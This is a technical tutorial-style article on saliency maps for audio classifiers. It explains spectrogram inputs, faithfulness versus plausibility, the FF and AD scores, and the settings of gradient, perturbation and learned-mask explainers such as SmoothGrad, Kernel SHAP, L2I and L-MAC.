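# Saliency maps for audio classifiers: how their settings change the explanation, and whether the explanation is faithful

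## What a saliency map of a sound is and what it is meant to show

An audio classifier is a trained model that labels a recording with, for example, a spoken word, a sound event, a disease, or "synthetic speech". It outputs the label and a score, but no explanation. A saliency map, which is one attempt to provide an explanation, is a set of importance values, one for each part of the recording. Readers take the parts with high values to be the ones that drove the decision. The procedure that computes the values is called the explainer.

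A classifier might label a ten-second clip from a back garden "dog" with a probability of 0.80, and an explainer might then produce a map in which two of the ten seconds stand out. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) studied cases like this in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*. They took clips with dog sounds from AudioSet, a large collection of labelled recordings, and explained the decisions of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, a neural network with a separate output for each of 527 kinds of sound. Their explainers divide a clip into 100-millisecond segments and give each segment one value, so the map of a ten-second clip has 100 values. Other explainers give a value to every frequency at every moment, which produces a heat map with many thousands of cells.

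The two bright seconds indicate that, according to this explainer with these settings, the sound in those seconds raised the "dog" score more than the rest did. That claim can be false, and even if it is true, it doesn't establish that the classifier recognised a bark there.

### From waveform to log-mel spectrogram

A digital recording is a waveform, a list of pressure readings taken at fixed intervals. At 16,000 readings a second, the garden clip has 160,000. Some classifiers take the waveform directly. However, a spectrogram, a grid of sound energy by time and frequency, is the more popular input, according to the survey *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026).

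The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) produces the grid. It slices the waveform into overlapping frames, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long, fades each frame out at its edges with a window function, and measures how strongly each frequency is present:

$$X[m,k] = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} w[n]\,x[n+mH]\,e^{-j2\pi kn/N}$$

Here $x$ is the waveform, $w$ the window, $N$ the frame length in samples, $H$ the step from one frame to the next, $m$ the frame index and $k$ the frequency index. Each $X[m,k]$ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of that frequency, and its phase gives where the wave is in its cycle. The spectrogram keeps the magnitude and drops the phase. With 30-millisecond frames and a 10-millisecond step, the garden clip becomes roughly 1,000 frames of 241 frequencies each, spaced 33 Hz apart. Longer frames separate neighbouring frequencies better but show less precisely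 when a sound occurs.

A log-mel spectrogram then compresses the grid. The mel scale, which follows human hearing, converts a frequency $f$ in hertz to $2595\log_{10}(1+f/700)$. The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, while that from 5,000 to 5,100 Hz covers about 20, so high frequencies are packed closer together. Filters spaced evenly on this scale add up the energy in each band (241 frequencies might become 64 bands), and a logarithm reduces the range of the energies.

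Both steps throw information away, so a masked log-mel spectrogram cannot be played back directly. The band totals do not determine the energies that went into them, and the phase is gone. Software can estimate a phase, but Wyse (2017), in *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes the most common technique as a long series of forward and inverse transforms that sometimes settles on a poor reconstruction. Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, avoid this problem with an explainer called L-MAC, which places its mask (the pattern of what to keep and what to remove) on the STFT magnitudes, before the mel compression. L-MAC then reuses the phase of the original recording and inverts the transform. The result is playable, though its phase still belongs to the full mixture of sounds and not to the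 part that the mask kept.

### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Many explainers come from image classification, and they run on a spectrogram with little change because it is also a two-dimensional grid. But in a photograph the nearer object hides the one behind it, so a pixel almost always belongs to one object, whereas sounds add together. Wyse calls sound objects "transparent" because several can have energy at the same frequency at once, and *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) makes the same distinction between images and sounds. If a car passes while the dog barks, a bright cell in the heat map contains energy from both, so the map cannot separate them and deleting the cell removes some of each.

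A bark also does not occupy one compact patch of the spectrogram. Many sounds have harmonics, components at multiples of a base frequency, which spread their energy along the frequency axis with gaps between. A rectangular block of the spectrogram may therefore contain parts of several sounds but no complete sound. Moving a cat higher in a photograph does not change what it is, but McLoughlin and colleagues point out that a large shift along the frequency axis can turn a pattern into a completely different sound.

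Audio classifiers can also use the silence in a recording. The clearest evidence comes from ASVspoof 2019, a public dataset for detectors of fake speech. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) showed that the length of the silence at the start and end of a recording alone carries considerable information about whether the speech is real, and that strong detectors get worse when this silence is trimmed. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that detectors could still pick out the output of text-to-speech systems when the speech was masked and only the silence was left. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026) recounts that the organisers of the 2021 ASVspoof challenge included hidden test sets without the non-speech intervals, and that the top-ranked systems did worse on them.

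So a map that highlights silence may look like a malfunction even when it is right. Many explainers also work by removing pieces of the sound and measuring how the score changes. They usually replace each piece with zeros, which are silence in a waveform. If a detector has learned to treat silence as evidence, replacing a piece with zeros removes one cue and adds another.

Saliency maps of sounds can be hard to interpret. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, made heat maps for networks that recognise spoken digits. The maps for "zero" and "one" differed, but the researchers found it difficult to connect the bright areas to familiar units such as phonemes. *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (2023) notes that experts are used to spectrograms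 and laypeople are not. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, give the example of a home monitor that reports an alarm. The householder would learn more from hearing the alarm separated from the sounds of a dog and a baby than from seeing part of a spectrogram highlighted.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

All these explainers are post-hoc, meaning that a user applies them to a trained classifier without changing it. Because a separate procedure produces the map, its agreement with the classifier has to be checked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about language-processing models, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. A saliency map is therefore faithful if it agrees with what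 the classifier actually used, and plausible if it agrees with what a person expects to see or hear.

An experiment by Bolaños and colleagues illustrates the difference between a plausible map and a faithful one. They added a cough to every "happy" utterance in a collection of emotional speech, and to no others, then trained one classifier on the original recordings and another on the altered ones. The area under the ROC curve for "happy", where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.761 for the first classifier to 0.943 for the second, so the second had very probably learned to detect coughs. For one utterance, the first classifier's map peaked on the word "great". If someone presented that map as an explanation of the second classifier, it would still be plausible, since "great" is a happy word, but it would be unfaithful because it would hide the cough.

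Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. This counts against much audio work, since Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, observe that most audio studies still rely on looking at the maps. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that a useful explanation is faithful. In their imaginary example, a text explainer highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users do better with it because nice-looking highlights go with correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail somewhere, and want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on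 which inputs.

How much faithfulness matters depends on what people want the maps for. One common claim is that maps expose shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task, like the cough or the silence. An unfaithful map is useless for this, and if it looks plausible it does harm by reassuring people. The stakes are higher in forensics, where an examiner might wish to show a court which moment of a recording revealed it as synthetic, or why a system matched a voice to a suspect. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar danger, in which a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In medicine, people hope partly for reassurance that a classifier of coughs or voices attends to meaningful acoustic patterns, as *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio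 Classification* (2026) puts it, and partly that the map will point to a sign of disease clinicians had not noticed. Discovering a new sign is the hardest case because nobody knows in advance what the map should look like.

Researchers can also use a map to form hypotheses, which they then test by other means. Becker and colleagues saw that their maps for a classifier of speakers' gender concentrated on low frequencies, and guessed that the network relied on the pitch of the voice and its first harmonics. They stretched or squeezed the frequency axis so that male voices took on roughly the pitch of female ones, and vice versa. Accuracy fell from about 96% to 20%, far below chance, so the network was mostly giving the opposite answer. This is good evidence that frequency position mattered, but weaker evidence that pitch in particular did, because stretching the whole axis also moves the resonances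 of the vocal tract.

### Two scores for a map

Researchers don't have access to the classifier's true reasons, so most use a removal test. They delete or isolate the highlighted sound and measure the change in the classifier's output, often with one of two scores.

The first, which Parekh and colleagues introduced under the name faithfulness (FF), is the fall in the class score when the highlighted part is missing:

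$$\mathrm{FF} = f(x)_c - f(x_{\text{removed}})_c$$

where $f(x)_c$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ on the whole recording. The garden clip scored 0.80 for "dog". If it scores 0.30 without the two bright seconds, FF is 0.50. A large value is good.

The other is average drop (AD), which Paissan and colleagues took over from work on image classifiers. It asks what happens when only the highlighted part remains, and expresses the loss as a percentage of the original score:

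$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max\left(0,\; f(x_n)_c - f(x_{n,\text{kept}})_c\right)}{f(x_n)_c}$$

If the two bright seconds score 0.60 by themselves, the loss is 0.20 out of 0.80, or 25%. Suppose a second clip scores 0.50 whole and 0.55 with only its highlighted part. The formula counts a gain as zero loss, so the average over the two clips is 12.5%, and a lower average is better. FF and AD can disagree. If a dog barks twice and the map marks only one bark, the score may stay high after that bark is removed because the other remains (poor FF), while the marked bark alone is enough for the label (good AD).

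Neither number directly measures faithfulness, despite the name of the first. A recording with part of it removed may be unlike anything in the training data, and Parekh and colleagues themselves warn that removal can leave artefacts with unpredictable effects on the output.

### Three groups of choices

When two studies report different results for "the same" explainer, the difference can come from three places, and it helps to keep them apart.

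One is the test used to score the map. Parekh and colleagues compute FF from probabilities and report the median over recordings, because outliers distort the mean. Paissan and colleagues describe FF as a fall in the logit (the raw output that a network converts into a probability) and report the mean. Bolaños and colleagues use log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and try removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50% of segments. The choice between probability and log-odds can by itself reverse the ranking of two maps. A fall from 0.80 to 0.30 is much bigger than a fall from 0.99 to 0.90 in probability (0.50 against 0.09), but slightly smaller in log-odds (2.23 against 2.40).

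Another setting is the input representation (waveform, STFT or log-mel) and its frame length. Paissan and colleagues scored several explainers on the same environmental sound classifier, applying the mask once to the STFT and once to the mel spectrogram. A plain gradient map had an FF of 0.05 on the STFT and 0.10 on the mel spectrogram. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from an "empty" reference input to the recording, rose from 0.07 to 0.12, and L-MAC rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. The switch changes both the map's grid and where the test deletes sound, so the higher scores do not show that the gradient maps became more faithful.

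Finally, the explainer has settings, or hyperparameters, that its user picks. For the dog clips, Bolaños and colleagues had to choose the segment length, whether to mask segments singly or in runs of three or five, the share of the clip to mask (20, 30 or 40%), the fill (zeros or noise) and the number of masked copies to run through the classifier (3,000).

The groups are not always clearly separate. The explainer of Parekh and colleagues has a relevance threshold that sets how much of the sound counts as highlighted. On a standard set of environmental sounds, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.1 raised the median FF from 0.002 to 0.113. Some of that rise must come from deleting more sound, although deleting a similar amount at random changed the score by less than 0.0001.

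## How the main methods compute a map, and the settings each one needs

The methods differ in what they need from the classifier. Gradient methods need its internal weights, because they trace the score back through the network to the input. Perturbation methods need only its outputs, because they run altered copies of the recording through it and compare the scores. Learned-mask methods train a second neural network on the classifier's internal signals and scores to pick out the relevant sound. In the formulas below, $f_c(x)$ is the classifier's score for class $c$ on input $x$, and $x_i$ is one value in that input, such as a cell of a log-mel spectrogram or a sample of a waveform.

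### Gradient methods

The plain gradient is the simplest map:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how much the "dog" score would change if the energy in one spectrogram cell rose slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes the values for all cells in one backward pass. A positive value means that a little more energy in that cell would raise the score. It doesn't mean that the energy already there produced the score.

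*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020), a study of image classifiers, counts the plain gradient among the methods that have no settings in principle. In practice, the user still has to choose whether to differentiate the logit or the probability. If the network's probabilities must sum to one, the "dog" probability depends on the scores of all the other classes, so its gradient also contains evidence about cats and cars. The user also has to choose how to treat the gradient's sign. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), also about images, takes the absolute gradient of the logit. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Music Content Analysis*, Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2017) made gradient maps for a singing detector and kept only positive values above 0.5 after normalisation. They also altered the backward pass to shrink negative gradients.

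Bansal and colleagues list two well-known weaknesses of plain gradients: they are often noisy, and they saturate. Once a loud bark has pushed the classifier's score for "dog bark" close to its maximum, making the bark slightly louder barely changes the score, so the gradient is near zero even though the bark is the reason for the label.

SmoothGrad deals with the noise by averaging. It adds random noise to the input $N$ times, computes the gradient each time and takes the mean:

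$$a_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\partial f_c(x+\varepsilon_n)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_n \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The user picks the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of noisy copies $N$. Bansal and colleagues start from $\sigma = 0.15$ and $N = 50$, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons* uses 0.15 and 64. These values suit images, but the same $\sigma$ has a different effect on different input representations. On a spectrogram of natural-log energies, noise of 0.15 typically multiplies or divides the energy of a cell by about 1.16, both in the bark and in the quiet passages. On a waveform, noise of a fixed size hardly alters a loud bark but can swamp the quiet around it.

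Integrated gradients is a response to saturation. It starts from a reference input $x'$, moves towards the recording in $m$ steps and collects the gradient along the way:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f_c\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

If the reference has a low "dog" score, the score must rise somewhere along the path, and the gradients are large there even if they are near zero at the end. Multiplying by $x_i - x'_i$ converts each gradient into a contribution to the change in score. With enough steps, the contributions add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$. If the garden clip scores 0.80 and the reference scores 0.05, the values in the map total 0.75.

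Both image studies use a reference made of zeros. In a waveform, zeros mean silence, but in a log-mel spectrogram, a zero is an energy of 1 in whatever units the software uses. Becker and colleagues subtracted the average of the training recordings from each of their spectrograms, so for a network like theirs a reference of zeros would be an average recording. The choice of reference matters because any input value that equals the reference gets an importance of exactly zero, whatever the classifier does with it. The number of steps controls how well the sum approximates an integral, and *Right for the Wrong Reasons* uses 64 steps.

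Grad-CAM stops before it gets back to the input. It was designed for convolutional networks, whose layers output stacks of feature maps. Each feature map $A^k$ is a coarse grid that records where in the sound one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight and adds them up:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

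Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a feature map, so $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient over that map. The maximum discards evidence against the class. Software then stretches the coarse grid to the size of the spectrogram.

Grad-CAM's main setting is the layer it uses. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) describes the usual choice, the final layer. Suppose a network halves both axes of the garden clip's spectrogram (1,000 frames by 64 bands) five times. Its last feature maps have about 31 by 2 cells, each covering a third of a second and half of the frequency range. A layer after only three halvings has 125 by 8 cells, which locate a sound more precisely, but the patterns at that depth are simpler and further from the decision. The smooth outlines of a Grad-CAM map come from stretching it to the spectrogram's size and don't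 reflect its real resolution.

Transformers such as the Audio Spectrogram Transformer have no convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM needs adapting. *XSQ-AST* (2026) adapts it for a network that rates synthetic speech and locates its artefacts. It averages gradients across the last transformer layer to get one value per time-frequency patch, then interpolates the result to the size of the mel input. The network outputs quality scores instead of classes, so the method uses a score of 1 in place of confidence in a class. The method is still called Grad-CAM, although it uses a different kind of layer and explains a different quantity.

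Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also runs backwards through the network, but it distributes the output score and doesn't simply compute a slope. Each neuron $j$ holds some relevance $R_j$, and passes it down to its inputs in proportion to what each input contributed to the neuron's activation. As Becker and colleagues give the rule:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i\leftarrow j}$$

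The contribution $z_{ij}$ is the activation of input $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. If a neuron with relevance 0.6 receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two inputs, those inputs get relevance 0.45 and 0.15. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which Kitłowski and colleagues call a conservation rule.

The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the same relevance of 0.6 is split into 18 and −17.4. Several variants avoid this. One adds a small constant to the denominator, and another treats positive and negative contributions separately. Users often combine them, with one rule for early layers and another for late ones. Becker and colleagues note that the exact definition depends on a layer's type and position, and that the user also specifies the relevance at the output, where the process starts. LRP is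 therefore a family of methods, and a study that doesn't report its rules leaves out the most important setting.

Becker and colleagues applied LRP to audio in 2018, using AudioMNIST, a dataset they recorded for the purpose. It contains 30,000 recordings of English digits, made by 60 speakers who each said all ten digits 50 times. They reduced the recordings to 8,000 samples a second and padded each one with zeros to one second. They trained one kind of network on spectrograms of 227 by 227 cells, and another directly on the 8,000 waveform samples. LRP then gave every cell or sample a positive or negative value, which they drew in red or blue.

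Under the basic rule, a sample of zero contributes zero to every neuron it feeds, so it receives no relevance, even if the network uses the position of the silence. The padding at both ends of the waveform maps therefore had to have no relevance, a result the researchers found intuitively plausible. Gradient times input, a common shortcut that multiplies each gradient by the input value, also assigns no relevance to samples of zero.

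A map of 8,000 samples is also hard to read. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) addresses this by placing a fixed, invertible transform in front of a trained waveform network and propagating relevance through both. The network's decisions stay the same, but the display domain becomes another setting, since the user can view the relevance of a spoken "seven" by time, by frequency or by both.

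The gradient family therefore needs these choices:

- For the plain gradient, the output to differentiate and the treatment of the sign. The other gradient methods inherit both.
- For SmoothGrad, the noise level, the number of noisy copies and the random seed.
- For integrated gradients, the reference input and the number of steps.
- For Grad-CAM, the layer.
- For LRP, the rule for each kind of layer and the starting relevance.

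*Right for the Wrong Reasons* reports that its settings were chosen by looking at representative examples rather than by optimising a score. This avoids tuning a map to the test later used to evaluate it, but choosing settings by eye tends to favour those that give plausible maps.

### Perturbation methods

Sliding occlusion replaces one patch of the spectrogram at a time and records how far the classifier's score drops. This drop is the patch's importance, and where patches overlap, the method averages their drops. The settings are the patch size, the step (or stride) and the fill. *Beyond saliency* (2025) uses this method to explain speech emotion classifiers. For images, *Right for the Wrong Reasons* uses patches of 12 by 12 pixels, moves them 8 pixels at a time and fills them with zeros. On the garden clip's spectrogram, the same settings would remove about 120 milliseconds and 12 of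 the 64 bands at once, and take 868 runs of the classifier.

Removing one patch at a time misses sounds that can stand in for each other. Suppose that a clip contains two barks and scores 0.80 for "dog". With either bark alone it scores 0.60, and with neither it scores 0.10. Occlusion gives each bark an importance of 0.20, although the two together account for 0.70. Most other perturbation methods therefore remove many combinations of segments and then work out what each one contributed. Bolaños and colleagues describe the procedure that these methods share, which in slightly finer steps is this:

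1. Divide the recording into $M$ segments and create $N$ masks. A mask $z$ is a list of $M$ ones and zeros, where one means "keep" and zero means "remove".
2. Apply each mask to the recording, put the fill in place of the removed segments, and run the classifier on the result.
3. Fit a surrogate model, a simple model that predicts the classifier's score from the mask alone.
4. Read the importance of each segment off the surrogate model.

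The cost is roughly that of running the classifier $N$ times, since fitting the surrogate takes very little time in comparison. If the surrogate is linear, step 3 is a weighted least-squares problem:

$$\min_{w_0,\dots,w_M}\ \sum_{n=1}^{N}\pi(z_n)\left[f_c(x_{z_n}) - w_0 - \sum_{k=1}^{M}w_k z_{nk}\right]^2 + \Omega(w)$$

Here $x_{z_n}$ is the recording after mask $z_n$ is applied, and the weight $w_k$ is the importance of segment $k$. The kernel $\pi$ determines how much each masked copy counts, and copies closer to the original usually count more. The term $\Omega$ penalises complicated solutions, such as those with large weights or many segments.

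The clip with two barks has only four possible masks. If they all count equally and there is no penalty, the best fit gives each bark a weight of 0.35, with $w_0 = 0.175$. That reflects their joint effect better than 0.20 does, but the surrogate predicts 0.875 for the whole clip instead of the true 0.80, because a linear model cannot represent the second bark adding less than the first. If the kernel makes the copy with neither bark count for almost nothing, the bark weights drop back to about 0.20.

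SoundLIME applies this procedure to music. Mishra and colleagues adapted it from LIME, an explainer others had used on text and images. Its segments can be stretches of time, single frequencies, or blocks of time and frequency. For two singing detectors that work on one-second excerpts, the team used ten 100-millisecond segments and 1,000 masked copies. For a neural network that takes 1.6 seconds of mel spectrogram, they used 24 blocks (six time spans by four frequency ranges) and 2,000 copies. Ten segments allow 1,024 masks, so 1,000 copies could cover a large share of them. But 24 blocks allow more than 16 million, so 2,000 copies are a tiny random sample, and the random seed becomes a setting too.

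SoundLIME removes a segment by setting it to zero, and its kernel is an exponential function of the cosine distance between the original and the masked copy. It then selects the three most influential segments step by step and refits the linear model on those three alone. The number three is chosen to keep the explanation short. Mishra and colleagues recommend segments of at least 100 milliseconds so that listeners can hear each one clearly, but the classifier's evidence may not come in pieces of that length.

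A block of time and frequency still contains any sounds that overlap there, so *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) uses separated sources instead of blocks. A source separation program, here Spleeter, first splits a song into estimated tracks such as piano, drums, vocals and bass. With $C$ sources and $\tau$ stretches of time, the explainer has $C \times \tau$ segments to switch on and off. It makes each masked copy by adding up the tracks that remain, so the mask (0, 1, 0, 1) leaves only the drums and bass. The surrogate is a linear regression with a penalty on the squared weights, fitted to 16,384 masked copies.

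With this method, the copies still sound like music, and the user can listen to the selected tracks. It works for classifiers of waveforms as well as spectrograms, and it has less need for a fill because the other sources keep playing when one is removed. However, the separation program becomes another setting. Haunschmid and colleagues acknowledge that such programs handle only a limited number of source types and can introduce artefacts. A separator trained on vocals and drums is of little use for the garden clip, and if some of the voice leaks into the "drums" track, the explanation will attribute that sound's influence to the drums.

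Kernel SHAP keeps the linear surrogate but takes its kernel from game theory. The aim is to give each segment its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the score over all the orders in which one could put the segments back. The kernel that achieves this depends only on the number of kept segments, $|z|$:

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M-|z|)}$$

With ten segments, a mask that removes one segment counts 70 times as much as one that removes five. The formula gives an infinite value for the complete recording and for the empty one, so the fit has to match both scores exactly. This means $w_0$ equals the score with everything removed, and $w_0$ plus all the weights equals the original score. For the clip with two barks, $w_0$ is 0.10 and each bark's weight is 0.35. The result depends on the fill, since removed segments may be replaced with silence, noise or an average sound.

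Bolaños and colleagues dropped the condition on $w_0$ because it made their results worse, so their "SHAP" is not quite the standard method. Their masks are also unusual for SHAP. They remove roughly 20 to 40% of the clip, while the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to masks that remove very few segments or almost all of them. On a clip of 100 segments, the standard kernel would give a mask that removes 20 segments nearly 40 million times more weight than one that removes 40, so masks that remove 40 would hardly affect the fit.

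To make each mask, the program picks a random starting point, removes a run of segments, and repeats until it has removed the required share. Runs can overlap, and the last one can overshoot, so a mask meant to remove 30 of 100 segments may remove 34. If the fill is noise, it is Gaussian, with the same mean as the recording and a standard deviation chosen at random from 0.1 to 1 times the average for the dataset.

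Bolaños and colleagues also replace the linear surrogate with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree splits the masked copies by whether a certain segment is present, then splits each group again by another segment, so it can represent that the second bark adds little once the first is there. A segment's importance is the total improvement from all splits that use it, normalised so that the importances sum to one. Because importances are never negative, the forest can show that a passing car affected the "dog" score but not that it lowered it, as a linear surrogate can. The forest also has its own settings, such as the number and depth of its trees.

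*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) builds on the random forest and adds a final setting, the percentile of importance below which it silences sound. Audio-language models then describe the remaining sound in words. The percentiles range from 75 to 99. On a ten-second clip with 100 segments, the 75th percentile would keep two and a half seconds of sound and the 99th a tenth of a second, so the choice largely determines whether the models have a recognisable event to describe.

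The surrogate methods need a way of dividing the sound (segment length, blocks or separated sources), a fill for the masked parts, a rule for drawing masks, the number of masked copies and a random seed. They also need a surrogate model, with its kernel and penalty, and a score for it to predict. SoundLIME fits probabilities, while Bolaños and colleagues fit log-odds, and a model that is linear in one is not linear in the other.

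### Learned masks

The methods in this group train a network once, on many recordings, and then produce each explanation with a quick forward pass, whereas surrogate methods start again with each recording. Most of the computation therefore happens during training, and most of the settings apply there too.

Listen to Interpret (L2I), by Parekh and colleagues, explains a decision in terms of recurring spectral patterns. It relies on non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a spectrogram $X$ of $F$ frequencies and $T$ frames by the product of two matrices without negative entries:

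$$X \approx WH$$

Each of the $K$ columns of $W$ is a spectral pattern, such as the harmonics of an alarm, and the matching row of $H$ gives its strength in each frame. Parekh and colleagues learned $W$ from training recordings and then left it fixed. They used 100 patterns for ESC-50, a collection of environmental sounds, and 80 for SONYC-UST, which contains recordings from noise sensors in New York.

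The interpreter network receives the outputs of the classifier's last three convolutional blocks and produces its own strengths $H_I$, which have to do two jobs. Multiplied by $W$, they should reproduce the recording's spectrogram. Averaged over time with learned weights and passed through a single linear layer, they should also reproduce the classifier's output. The training loss combines both demands with a penalty that keeps most of the strengths near zero:

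$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mimic}} + \alpha\,\lVert X - WH_I\rVert_2^2 + \beta\,\lVert H_I\rVert_1$$

To explain a "dog" decision, L2I multiplies the time-averaged strength $\bar h_k$ of each pattern by its weight $\theta_{c,k}$ for "dog" in the linear layer, and divides by the largest such product in absolute value:

$$r_k = \frac{\bar h_k\,\theta_{c,k}}{\max_l |\bar h_l\,\theta_{c,l}|}$$

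L2I keeps every pattern whose relevance $r_k$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If three patterns have products of 4, 1 and −2, their relevances are 1, 0.25 and −0.5. A threshold of 0.2 keeps the first two, and 0.3 keeps only the first. To turn the selection into sound, L2I computes the share of each spectrogram cell that the selected patterns account for, multiplies the original cell by that share, and inverts the result using the recording's phase.

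The relevances describe the linear layer that imitates the classifier, not the classifier itself. If the layer and the classifier disagree on a recording, L2I explains a decision the classifier did not make. The settings are the number of patterns $K$, the penalty used when learning them, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the choice of classifier layers, and $\tau$. Only $\tau$ can be changed without retraining, and Parekh and colleagues admit that tuning the rest takes some experience with deep networks and audio.

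L-MAC, by Paissan and colleagues, drops the fixed patterns and the imitation. Its decoder takes internal signals from the classifier (the four deepest levels in their experiments) and outputs a mask $M$ over the spectrogram. During training, the program applies the mask, converts the result to the features that the classifier expects, and checks what the classifier makes of both the kept part and the removed part. The classifier stays frozen, and the decoder learns to minimise

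$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}\big(f(M\odot X),\,y\big) - \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}\big(f((1-M)\odot X),\,y\big) + R(M)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell. The label $y$ is the classifier's own decision, right or wrong, because the aim is to explain that decision. Both losses are cross-entropies, the negative logarithm of the probability for $y$. For the garden clip, a mask that keeps exactly the two bright seconds has a keep term of 0.51 (from a score of 0.60) and a remove term of 1.20 (from 0.30). Because the remove term has a minus sign, the decoder tries to make it large, that is, to leave no trace of the dog in the removed part.

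The regulariser $R$ includes $\lambda_s\lVert M\rVert_1$, the sum of the mask's values times a constant. The keep term favours large masks, and as the formula is written, the remove term usually does too. If the mask keeps everything, the removed part is silent, and silence rarely scores high for "dog". Paissan and colleagues, however, describe the remove term as favouring small masks. When both terms favour large masks, only the regulariser pushes towards a small one, so $\lambda_s$ largely decides how much of the sound the map highlights.

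An optional fine-tuning stage adds $\lambda_g\lVert M\odot X - X\rVert$ to the regulariser, which improves the quality of the masked sound by pulling it towards the original. Paissan and colleagues tried values of 4, 16 and 32 for $\lambda_g$. If the training data include added noise, the target is the clean recording. The added term does not depend on which parts of the sound the classifier used, so a complete, clean bark would satisfy it even if the classifier had used only the first few milliseconds. To limit this problem, they fine-tune only on recordings whose mask is already similar enough to the target. The similarity threshold is another setting.

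*Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Della Libera and colleagues, 2024) restates L-MAC with mask values anywhere between 0 and 1, although the word "binary" in the original L-MAC paper suggests that the mask either keeps or removes each cell. The zero-shot paper also extends the method to classifiers that accept any text description as a label. In this version, the decoder also receives the text, so the same recording can have one map for "the sound of a dog" and another for "the sound of a car".

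To make the explanation audible, L-MAC scales each STFT magnitude by the mask and reattaches the original phase:

$$x_{\text{explanation}} = \mathrm{ISTFT}\big((M\odot X)\,e^{jX_{\text{phase}}}\big)$$

The inverse transform (ISTFT) turns every frame back into a short piece of waveform and adds the overlapping pieces together. A cell with a magnitude of 0.5, a phase of 60 degrees and a mask value of 0.2 goes into the inverse transform with a magnitude of 0.1 and the same phase.

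The phase of the full mixture is nearly correct where one sound dominates a cell, but not where two overlap. If a bark and a car have equal magnitudes in a cell and phases of 0 and 90 degrees, the mixture's phase is 45 degrees, and no mask value can recover the bark's phase of 0 degrees. The listener hears the phase error as an artefact. Because the frames overlap, the STFT of the finished waveform also generally differs slightly from the masked STFT used to produce it. During training, the classifier's features are computed from the masked STFT, so a person hears something close, but not identical, to what the classifier received.

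LMAC-TD, by Mancini, Paissan and colleagues (2024), in *LMAC-TD*, avoids the borrowed phase by producing a waveform directly. It adds parts of SepFormer, a network for separating speakers. SepFormer's encoder converts the waveform into a learned representation $H_e$, which takes the place of the STFT. A decoder like L-MAC's converts the classifier's internal signals into a representation $H_d$ of the same size. LMAC-TD mixes the two, computes a mask from the mixture, and applies it to $H_e$:

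$$M = \mathrm{MaskNet}\big(\alpha H_d + (1-\alpha)H_e\big), \qquad x_{\text{explanation}} = \mathrm{Decoder}(M\odot H_e)$$

The same decoder produces the removed part, with $1-M$ in place of $M$. The loss again has a keep term, a remove term and a regulariser. Here the regulariser sums the STFT magnitudes of the explanation.

Mancini and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.75 and 1 for a new setting, the mixing weight $\alpha$. At 1, the mask depends only on what the classifier computed, while at 0 it depends only on the sound, and the classifier influences it solely through the training loss. The weights of the three loss terms are 5 for keeping, 0.2 for removing and 6 for the regulariser. Mancini and colleagues chose these weights mainly by listening to the results, while also considering faithfulness. Like choosing image maps by eye, this can favour settings that produce convincing explanations,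 whether or not they are faithful.

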